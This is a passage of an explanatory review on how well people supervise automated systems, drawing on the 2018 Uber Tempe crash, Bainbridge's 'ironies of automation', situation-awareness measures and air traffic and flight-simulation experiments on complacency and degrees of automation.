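# Human supervision of autonomous systems: can higher autonomy improve monitoring?

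## What supervising an autonomous system involves

Supervisory control means overseeing a machine as it performs a task, with the power to redirect it or take over. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot flies, as do operators in power station control rooms and test drivers in automated cars. Most of the job is watching. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how well people do this job, and much of what they found is discouraging. But some studies report that supervisors understood the situation better when the machine did more of the work.

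### One operator and one car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo driven by software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a test operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the operator's evening almost second by second.

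The operator's duties were to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. The car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously labelled the woman a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded her track, so it never predicted her path. It registered the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then hold back hard braking for one second, partly to let false alarms clear and partly to give the operator time to step in. The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a video. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would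 have had two to four seconds to start responding.

About nineteen minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. So she could take over quickly when alerted, but the later failure came with no useful warning, and she had to notice it herself.

That is the hard part of passive monitoring, which means watching a system without controlling it in order to notice when something goes wrong. Researchers describe three ways in which it breaks down:

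- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch passes.
- Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants.
- The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a failure and taking over after a period of not controlling the system.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. Time on watch explains less, because her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came on the first loop of the route, more than twenty minutes before the crash. But one crash, without a comparison, cannot show that autonomy caused the inattention. People look at phones in ordinary cars too, and her supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the cabin camera footage.

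### Watching and controlling

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did much to establish the idea of supervisory control, divided the supervisor's work into six functions, which he lists in *Automation* as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Engineers had done the planning and programming long before the Tempe operator got into the car, which left her to monitor and, if necessary, intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought this typical. In a passage quoted in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, she named monitoring and taking over as the two general kinds of task that automation leaves to an operator.

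A driver in manual control monitors the road as part of steering. The road demands a correction every second or so, and the car's response shows at once whether the correction was right. Someone who only watches gets no such feedback and has no immediate need to look. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) tried to standardize the terms after finding that specialists in their own working group disagreed about what "the loop" was. They define a driver's state by both physical control and monitoring. A driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who monitors without controlling is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop. By these definitions, Uber's safety plan assumed an operator who was on the loop, but the operator was out of the loop for much of the trip.

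The distinction matters because some writers use "out of the loop" for anyone whose hands are off the wheel. They thereby assume by definition that giving up control leads people to stop paying attention, which is what experiments are supposed to test.

### What the machine does, and what the supervisor knows

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of machines. Most later work uses the framework from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages at which a machine can take over work: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. At each stage the machine may do a little or a lot. For instance, it may suggest a course of action and wait for approval, or proceed unless someone objects.

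The degree of automation rises as the machine does more within a stage and as it takes on later stages. Below, "higher autonomy" means a higher degree of automation.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes an air traffic control experiment that compared two degrees of automation. Students watched a simulated sector for pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. Half of them used lower-degree automation, which only helped with analysis. It highlighted every pair on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged which pairs would actually conflict and moved one of the aircraft. The other half used higher-degree automation, which found the conflicts and also resolved them by changing an aircraft's altitude.

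A real system's degree of automation can vary with the situation. The Tempe car handled all four stages in routine driving. In an emergency that called for braking harder than 0.71 g, its design left the action to the human, at least for the first second. Its degree of automation was therefore high for nearly the whole trip and dropped when the operator was least prepared for it.

To cope with such a moment, the supervisor needs situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. Perception is noticing the elements that matter, comprehension is understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projection is predicting what they will do next. In Tempe, the supervisor would have needed to see a figure on the roadway, understand that she was walking into the car's lane, and predict that the car would hit her.

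A supervisor has to understand what the machine is doing as well as what is happening around it. Even if the operator had seen the pedestrian in time, she would still have had to judge whether the car was going to brake, and the tablet, which showed the route and the car's movement, would have helped her little. Transparency is how much a system shows its supervisor of its state, reasons, plans and uncertainty. It can vary while the degree of automation stays the same.

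### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act, or accepting its output, without checking. The two often go together, but not always. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley noted that workload and risk also influence whether people use it, and that large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. A busy operator may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to check it. The Tempe gaze record is evidence of reliance, but we cannot tell from it whether the operator trusted the car or was simply bored.

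Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and its reliability. According to *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a paper on trust in supervisory tasks, operators who trust too little spend effort checking the system's output and may miss critical information, while those who trust too much become less vigilant.

In the air traffic experiment, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly, so a well-calibrated student would have expected it to miss about one in five. Good calibration is harder to define for a car. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An operator who correctly judged the car's average reliability could still have badly misjudged how it would handle the situation that led to the death.

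Routine performance (results while the automation works as intended) must be measured separately from failure performance (results when it fails). Suppose an automated system resolves 24 of 30 conflicts and its supervisor catches three of the six it misses. Together they resolve 27, or 90 percent. A person who resolves 26 without automation looks slightly worse, at 87 percent. But the combined score doesn't show that the supervisor caught only half of the conflicts that depended on a human.

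Griffiths and colleagues measured failure performance by whether students resolved a conflict that the automation had missed and how long they took. Students with the lower degree of automation were faster. This fits the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation helps more in routine operation and hurts more when it fails (taller trees fall harder). In the meta-analysis associated with the name, which pooled many experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved, while situation awareness and failure performance got worse. Griffiths and colleagues also note exceptions to this pattern.

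### How researchers measure awareness

Situation awareness is a state of knowledge, so researchers have to measure it indirectly. They mostly use three methods, which can produce different results for the same person.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by Mica Endsley, freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation. Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) used questions of this type in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. Their 31 participants worked through a 24-minute aircraft simulation that stopped twelve times, at unpredictable intervals. At each stop they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91. They might have to say whether a certain fuel pump was on (perception), whether the level in a tank was rising or falling (comprehension),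 or whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds (projection).

The method's main strength is that answers are either right or wrong, but it has several weaknesses. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will get about half of them right. Blanking the screen makes the exercise partly a memory test, so a supervisor who knows exactly where to find a value but doesn't remember it will score badly. The questions cover only what the experimenter thought to ask. Nobody can freeze a real aircraft, so nearly all evidence of this kind comes from simulators.

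In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay visible and the task keeps running while the operator answers questions. She accepts each question when ready, and the main measure is how quickly she then answers correctly, so knowing where to look improves her score. But a slow answer may only mean that she was busy, and a question about a pump prompts her to look at it, which may correct the lapse the researcher hoped to detect.

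The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves, usually after the task is over. The ratings fall into three groups: the demands of the situation on attention (D), the attention the person had available (S, for supply) and the person's understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

Self-rating is easy to administer and works outside the simulator. But a supervisor who missed a pedestrian is unaware of the miss and can honestly report excellent understanding, so the rating may reflect confidence more than knowledge. If a more autonomous system makes the job feel less demanding, the demand term D in the formula also falls and the score rises, even if the supervisor knows no more than before.

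*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) shows how hard self-ratings of awareness can be to interpret. Drivers in a simulated automated car did a second task while the car gave them different amounts of spoken information about stopped vehicles ahead. Compared with the control condition, the fullest messages, which also told drivers whether they needed to take control, raised both trust and self-rated situation awareness (SART). Drivers also spent less of their time looking at the road, 12.5 percent compared with 18 percent. The messages may have told drivers what they needed to know, so that they could safely look away, or drivers may have felt better informed than they were. The self-ratings fit both explanations, and asking drivers a few factual questions would have helped to distinguish them.

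### Three comparisons

Studies of supervision make three different comparisons, and a good deal of the apparent disagreement between them comes from mixing these up.

Some studies measure how giving up control affects performance by comparing people who operate a system with people who only watch it. Merat and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Kessel from around 1980, which found that people outside the manual control loop were slower to detect a change in how the system responded, and recovered less well, than people who had stayed in it.

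In other studies, both groups supervise a system, and the experimenter varies how much it does on its own. The air traffic experiment comes close to this design, but students using the less autonomous system still judged and resolved every conflict by hand, so the difference between the groups is partly the difference between acting and watching.

A third type of study keeps the autonomy the same and changes the display, as the driving experiment did with its spoken messages. It measures how much the information helps a person whose role has not changed.

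These comparisons can't substitute for one another. Suppose people driving by hand answer 80 percent of awareness questions correctly, people watching a car that often needs help answer 50 percent, and people watching a more capable car answer 60 percent. A researcher who compares driving with watching will correctly report that automation reduces awareness, and one who compares the two cars will correctly report that more autonomy improves it. The finding that watching is worse than driving doesn't show which car people monitor better.

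A more autonomous system often comes with a better screen or clearer messages. If its supervisors are more aware, the display may be the reason, and it might have helped as much on the less autonomous system. Researchers must hold the display constant before they can attribute a gain to autonomy. They should also hold the failure rate constant, since supervisors who see more failures have more reason to look.

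In practice, the choice is often between two systems that a person will only watch, so the drawbacks of giving up control apply to both. It is still an open question whether a supervisor can be better at noticing failures and taking over when watching the more autonomous system. Where a study reports such a gain, the cause could be the autonomy itself or something that came along with it.

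## Why more autonomy might weaken or improve monitoring

Researchers have offered reasons why a supervisor might monitor a system better or worse when it becomes more autonomous, even if the supervisor's only job before and after the change is to watch. Most of the reasons to expect worse monitoring appear in a 1983 paper.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator stands by for abnormal conditions. She argued that designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, but still leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

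Bainbridge gave several reasons why an operator might struggle to take over from an automated system. Manual skills decay without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching may have lost practice, and when the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. His knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Finally, he lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over from a computer within seconds has no time to do this.

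She also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy out readings without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and he may lack the knowledge to do even that.

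Most of this compares acting with watching, but one of her points applies to the choice between a less and a more autonomous system. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice all day. The most successful automation seldom needs an operator to intervene, so it may require the most investment in training.

Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In remarks published by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett similarly said that supervising an autopilot is easier for pilots who are used to flying by hand. Experiments with experienced operators may therefore underestimate how much automation will eventually weaken monitoring.

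### Rare failures and wandering attention

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, whom the British military commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his two-hour test, in which observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, places most of the usual decline in the first 15 minutes.

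Researchers disagree about the cause, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* sets out the two main camps. On overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. On underload theories, watching demands so little that people respond automatically and their attention drifts. The two have opposite implications here. If more autonomy lightens the supervisor's job, overload theories imply a slower decline and underload theories a faster one. (It may not lighten the job. A system that acts on its own can still be tiring to watch.)

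Autonomy can make the supervisor's job less eventful. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) tabulates how far automated test cars in California travelled between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving and a human took over. Mercedes-Benz reported 1.5 miles in 2015, and Waymo reported 5,596 miles in 2017. At a steady 30 miles per hour, the Mercedes-Benz figure works out to one disengagement every three minutes and the Waymo figure to one every 187 hours, or more than four working weeks. That gap is large enough to change the nature of the job, even though companies may not all count disengagements in the same way.

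People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been watching. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect in clinicians screening for breast cancer, who missed cancers at 1 percent prevalence that they found at 50 percent prevalence.

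Nobody in these experiments was supervising a machine. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the task also differs from Mackworth's, because his signals vanished quickly, while a screening image stays up until the viewer moves on. Supervisors of automation face both kinds of signal, such as a brief warning and a wrong setting that stays on the screen for an hour. Rare signals seem to be harder to detect in both tasks, so they are probably harder for supervisors to detect too.

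Some of these misses may occur because observers sensibly become more reluctant to report doubtful signals. When real signals are rare, most such reports would be wrong. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss research that attributes much of the vigilance decrement to this reluctance, and less of it to a loss of ability to distinguish signals from noise. An instruction to report anything odd might help a reluctant supervisor, but not one who no longer sees the fault. Studies have to record false alarms as well as detections to tell the two causes apart.

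Supervisors may also turn their attention elsewhere. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), operators who feel that a reliable system doesn't need them put less effort into monitoring it. Some of this reduction in effort is reasonable, so not all of it counts as complacency.

The same review describes an experiment by Casner and Schooler, who interrupted pilots during simulated approaches to ask what they were thinking about. When pilots had more automation and nothing to do, their minds wandered more, and they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. But the more recent *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Perhaps people's minds wander when they are idle, whatever they think of the machine. If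 so, making a system more reliable would not further distract a supervisor who was already idle.

### Memory and feedback

People may also remember less of what a machine did for them. Bainbridge drew on memory research showing that people retain information better the more they have thought about its meaning. An operator has to think about why a valve should close when deciding to close it, but not when watching a computer do it. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office published when she was the service's chief scientist, lists this shift from active to passive processing as one of three causes of lost awareness, along with poor vigilance and interfaces that give too little feedback. In a study that Gouraud and colleagues cite, air traffic controllers who only watched the traffic were slower to answer questions about it than those who controlled it, and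 they recalled less as it grew heavier.

A person's sense of responsibility may also matter. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reviews evidence that people who work with a machine feel less that they are causing what happens, and that their brains then respond more weakly to bad outcomes. This might slow a supervisor's reaction even when they are looking at the right screen, though the review describes the relation between control, responsibility and monitoring as unsettled.

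Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller that keeps opening the inlet valve will hold the level steady, and an operator who watches only the level will see nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. A more capable controller can compensate for longer, so the operator may face a worse problem with less warning. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

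### The automation conundrum

Endsley combines several of these mechanisms in what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Unlike most of Bainbridge's argument, this claim directly compares less and more autonomous systems.

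In the conundrum, the machine both does more and fails less. These changes often occur together, but they could weaken monitoring in different ways. When the machine does more, the supervisor processes events passively and gets less feedback. When it fails less, the signals become rarer and looking away seems safer. An experiment that changes the degree of automation but keeps the failure rate fixed therefore tests only part of the conundrum.

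In a press summary of her work, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), Endsley concluded that while success depends on human oversight, the conundrum "will undermine performance and safety in many applications". This goes further than the conundrum itself, because worse monitoring can coincide with better results. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | System A | System B |
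|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 decisions | 10 | 2 |
| Share of errors the watcher catches | 80% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 1 |

System B's watcher is much worse at catching errors than system A's, but only one error gets through, compared with two for system A. System B makes only two errors in total, so even if its watcher caught none, no more would get through than with system A.

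The search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues shows the same pattern. The reported miss rates work out to about 35 missed targets per 1,000 images when half the images contain a target, 16 when a tenth do and three when one in a hundred does. People missed a larger share of the targets as targets became rarer, but the total number of misses still fell because there were far fewer targets to find.

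This reasoning assumes all errors are equally harmful, which may be wrong. The errors that remain in a better system could be the strange cases nobody planned for. If system B's errors are on average more than twice as harmful as system A's, system A with its better watcher is safer.

### How more autonomy could help

The most familiar argument that higher autonomy improves monitoring is that a machine needing less help leaves its supervisor more attention for everything else. Bainbridge reviewed some early evidence. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported deeper planning during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they no longer had to fly as well. In abnormal environmental conditions, however, pilots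 with the autopilot planned less, perhaps because it was already dealing with the problem. The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues offers indirect support. Among students with lower-degree automation, those who reported a higher workload were less accurate when they returned to manual control.

Higher autonomy frees a supervisor's attention only if she stops doing the automated work herself. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Supervisors who do stop may think about unrelated things, as Casner and Schooler's pilots might have done. Higher autonomy seems most likely to help when the supervisor has other useful work that competes for her attention.

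A more autonomous system might also behave more consistently. A delivery robot that handles its whole route the same way every day is easier to predict than one that stops to ask for help at irregular moments, and a supervisor who knows what to expect can notice a departure from it. The U.S. Air Force report counts consistency among the traditional strengths of automation, at least in the situations designers had in mind. But the same report warns that systems become more complex, and harder for people to understand and predict, as designers extend them to more situations. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) raises similar concerns about people's understanding of AI. Whether autonomy makes a system easier to predict may depend on how the designers achieved it.

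*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* states that moving from controlling a system to supervising it impairs people's ability to foresee its decisions. Griffiths and colleagues also found that when students with the lower degree of automation trusted it more than they usually did, they returned to manual control more accurately. The researchers suggest that this extra trust may have reflected a better sense of when the automation would err. An earlier experiment with a higher degree of automation found the opposite. If the researchers' interpretation is right, these results favour the less autonomous system.

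More autonomy might also improve monitoring by reducing handovers. Bainbridge noted that people take time to switch between monitoring and controlling, even when they choose the moment. They can also lose track of whether they or the system is in control. Gouraud and colleagues recall the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew, occupied with a warning light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Fewer handovers create fewer chances for such confusion, but they also give the supervisor less practice, so each remaining handover could be harder. More autonomy may therefore improve routine supervision but make supervision worse in rare emergencies.

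Another argument is that a supervisor can give up manual control only once. A driver who switches from steering to monitoring loses the feedback from her own actions. If her employer later replaces the car with a more autonomous one, that loss should not grow, and any benefit from the better car might then become visible.

This argument seems right, but it covers only the losses that come from not acting. More autonomy can still make failures rarer and lead the supervisor to look away more. Many jobs also combine acting and watching. A supervisor who takes over ten times a day still has some control, and she would lose most of it if a new system reduced that to once a month.

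### Better displays and flattering measures

Some reported gains in monitoring may come from the better displays that more autonomous systems often have. To support operators' awareness, Endsley recommends displays that show what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. But Bainbridge wondered whether operators learn less about the plant from a display that is too easy to read, since they no longer have to think about what it means.

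The measure of awareness may also favour the more autonomous system. Self-ratings can rise because the job feels easier, and factual questions can become easier to answer without watching. Suppose researchers ask whether a robot will still be moving in 30 seconds. If the less autonomous robot stops half the time and the more autonomous one almost never stops, "yes" is nearly always right for the second robot, so a supervisor who hasn't been watching will score well by always giving that answer. Researchers can check for this by putting the same questions to people who know how the robot usually behaves but haven't watched that run. If they also score higher on the more autonomous robot, the questions are easier for that robot.

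### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation predicts something different when a more autonomous system replaces a less autonomous one.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement (underload) | Detection falls faster with time on watch, with little difference in the first minutes |
| Vigilance decrement (overload) | Detection falls more slowly if the new system really makes watching less demanding |
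| Rarer failures | Misses rise as failures become rarer, and the difference disappears when both systems fail equally often |
| Attention leaves reliable automation | Supervisors look less at the underlying information, and look more again after a recent failure |
| Weaker memory | Supervisors recall less of what the machine handled, even when they were looking at it |
| Lost feedback | They are especially late to notice gradual faults, and improve when the display shows how the machine is compensating |
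| Freed attention | Awareness improves when supervisors have other demanding work, and hardly at all when they don't |
| Steadier behaviour | Supervisors predict the machine's next action better and notice departures from routine sooner |
| Fewer handovers | The gain comes from the minutes around each switch, and disappears when both systems hand over equally often |
| No control left to lose | Awareness drops sharply between acting and watching, then changes little between two systems that people only watch |
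| Better display | The less autonomous system shows the same gain when it gets the same display |
| Flattering measure | Awareness scores rise, but supervisors detect failures no better |

Several of these effects can occur in the same person. Freed attention might help a supervisor answer questions about the surrounding traffic, while the rarity of failures makes her slower to catch one. Researchers would then correctly report a gain if they questioned her during routine operation and a loss if they staged a failure.

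### Trust can pay off without better monitoring

Some studies report a closer link between trust and performance when the system does more, and this too could arise without any improvement in monitoring. Suppose a supervisor accepts a share d of the machine's decisions without checking and checks the rest. If R is the machine's accuracy and H is the accuracy after a human check, then

Accuracy = dR + (1 − d)H

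As an illustration, let H be 0.85 and compare a supervisor who accepts a fifth of the decisions unchecked with one who accepts four-fifths:

| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine (R = 0.95) | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Inaccurate machine (R = 0.70) | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The effect of relying more on the machine depends on R − H, the machine's accuracy minus the supervisor's. Assuming that trust leads a supervisor to check less, the more trusting supervisor gets better results with the accurate machine because she interferes less. Checking less makes her results worse when the machine is inaccurate. Supervisors are equally good at checking in every case, since H stays at 0.85. So if trust goes with good performance on a more autonomous system, the reason may just be that the machine is more accurate than its supervisors.

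A face-matching experiment fits this pattern. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged pairs of faces with advice from a system that was 95 percent accurate. Those who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, improved more with its help (a rank correlation of 0.32). But even the participants who trusted it were less accurate than the system alone.

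The formula assumes that supervisors check decisions at random, but a good supervisor focuses on the hard cases. Suppose the inaccurate machine is right 95 percent of the time on easy cases and 45 percent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, which gives the same average of 70 percent. A supervisor who checks a random half of the cases reaches about 78 percent accuracy overall. One who accepts the easy cases and checks the hard ones reaches 90 percent, if her checks are still 85 percent accurate. Both accept half the decisions unchecked, so a study that records only how often people rely on the machine would not distinguish them.

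## Laboratory experiments in which automation weakened monitoring

Most of the evidence that automation weakens monitoring comes from simulators, where experimenters can choose when a machine fails and see who notices. Many of these experiments change both how much the machine does and whether the person still acts at the same time.

### Directing traffic and only watching it

In the 1990s, US aviation planners proposed Free Flight, under which airlines and pilots would choose their own routes and pilots would be largely responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. This would have shifted controllers' work from directing traffic toward monitoring it. Two experiments tested how well controllers would monitor traffic by comparing monitoring with active control.

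Willems and Truitt (1999) ran the earlier experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration and reported it in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*. Controllers from several US centres learned a fictional sector in four 40-minute practice runs, then worked four 30-minute scenarios with moderate or heavy traffic. They either directed the aircraft as they would at work or watched without giving instructions or talking to pilots.

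The researchers measured situation awareness with SPAM's timed questions. Controllers answered more slowly when they were only watching than when they were directing aircraft. Heavier traffic slowed their answers sharply when they were watching but made no difference when they were directing. They also put more aircraft labels back in the right place from memory after directing traffic than after watching. Being busier is unlikely to explain the slower answers, because the controllers reported a lower workload when watching.

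The controllers didn't notice the loss. They rated their awareness about the same whether they had directed the traffic or watched it, so self-ratings alone would have shown no effect.

The number and length of the controllers' glances stayed much the same, although the order in which they looked at things changed. Willems and Truitt suspected that the sessions were too short to alter practised habits. Still, the controllers seem to have taken in less from a similar amount of looking, which fits the idea that people process events less deeply when they don't have to act on them.

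Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) also varied the controllers' role and the traffic, with an average of 11 aircraft in the moderate scenarios and 17 in the heavy ones. Their abstract reports 18 controllers, but *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), an unsigned summary and the source of the figures below, reports 14. When directing traffic, controllers had to find potential conflicts and instruct the aircraft to resolve them. When watching, they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict. The researchers reused the same traffic in both roles, with the sector rotated and the aircraft renamed, so that neither role had easier conflicts.

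On average, controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead when directing traffic and 197 seconds ahead when watching it. The difference came from the heavy-traffic scenarios, in which watchers flagged conflicts nearly two minutes later and so had less time to act. In moderate traffic, watching caused no such delay. Controllers missed 65 percent of conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic, and the share missed did not differ significantly between directing and watching.

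Some of that delay may be due to different incentives. Controllers who have to resolve a conflict benefit from spotting it early, but those who only have to click a button lose nothing by waiting until they are sure. The controllers who only monitored were also watching pilots who kept their own aircraft apart. Metzger and Parasuraman assumed that this resembles monitoring a machine, but people may trust machines differently than they trust pilots.

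In both experiments, watching traffic instead of directing it did the most harm when traffic was heavy. A likelier explanation than boredom is that controllers who direct traffic already know where they sent each aircraft, while those who only watch have to work this out from the screen, which gets harder with every aircraft. If boredom were the main problem, watching should have done more harm in quiet traffic, which is duller.

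### A computer that misses faults

In other experiments, participants are busy with manual tasks while a computer handles one part of the job. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed to provide the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for faults and corrected them.

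*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer drifted from its normal position. If the computer caught the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

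For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of that group and nine for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, the variable group caught more of the faults the computer had missed. Their detection rate was above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned off the computer's fault detection. The constant group then improved but did not catch up.

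During practice without computer help, the two groups had monitored the gauges equally well. They also performed alike at steering and fuel management, so the variable group's better detection didn't come from neglecting those tasks. This supports calling the constant group complacent, because they could apparently have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at their other work.

This study makes none of the three comparisons. Everyone had the same role, the same display and the same degree of automation, and only the pattern of reliability differed. It still helps to test some of the explanations for poor monitoring. People whose computer missed two faults per block did about as badly as people whose computer missed seven, so the number of failures mattered less than whether the rate ever changed. The result also complicates the argument that a steadier machine is easier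 to monitor, since here the computer with the steady failure rate got the worse monitoring. (A steady failure rate doesn't make individual failures predictable, of course. Participants couldn't know which fault the computer would miss next.)

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very well when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whichever pattern of reliability the automation had. So the problem was where people directed their attention when they had other work. The instructions may help explain why detection in the constant-reliability group was so poor. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, although they also said that the computer was imperfect and needed supervision. Both groups received these instructions, so they can't explain the difference between the groups.

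The 1992 report also describes an experiment with a more encouraging result. Researchers divided 24 young adults into groups of six. In three of the groups, participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one task to the computer for ten minutes and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times. This compares doing a task by hand with watching the computer do it, but only for one of the three tasks.

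People steered more accurately while the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, which is direct evidence that automation can free attention, although the benefits generally shrank with practice. They performed about as well after taking a task back as they had before giving it up. The ten-minute break may have been too short for them to lose touch with the task, or the groups of six may have been too small to show the loss. Their supervision was mediocre. When asked afterwards, they reported half of the small errors the computer made in steering, 40 percent of those in watching the gauges and 25 percent of those in managing fuel.

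### Giving up control by degrees

These experiments mostly treat automation as either on or off, but in 1995 Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people kept. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make decisions, and the system later failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control a person had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing of information most likely caused it.

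Participants had no other task competing for their attention, so the explanation for the missed gauge faults doesn't apply here. Automation seems able to weaken monitoring in at least two ways. People may stop checking because they have other things to do, or they may keep looking but understand less.

Endsley and Kiris took their results as support for intermediate levels of automation, where the machine helps but the person stays involved. Endsley and Kaber tested this idea in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), using a simulated control task and many ways of dividing the work between person and computer. Both experiments range from manual control to highly automated systems, so they combine two comparisons, acting versus watching and less versus more autonomy.

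Awareness fell with more automation in the 1995 experiment but rose in the 1999 one. Onnasch and colleagues later converted both results to a common scale from −1 to 1 and found correlations between the degree of automation and awareness of −0.84 and +0.60, respectively. The 1999 experiment came from one of the researchers best known for warning that automation reduces awareness. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in 1995 (also −0.84) and hardly changed in 1999 (+0.03), so the gain in awareness did not make people better at taking over.

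### The lumberjack meta-analysis

Individual experiments had produced conflicting results, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 studies. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked other researchers for unpublished reports. They included studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

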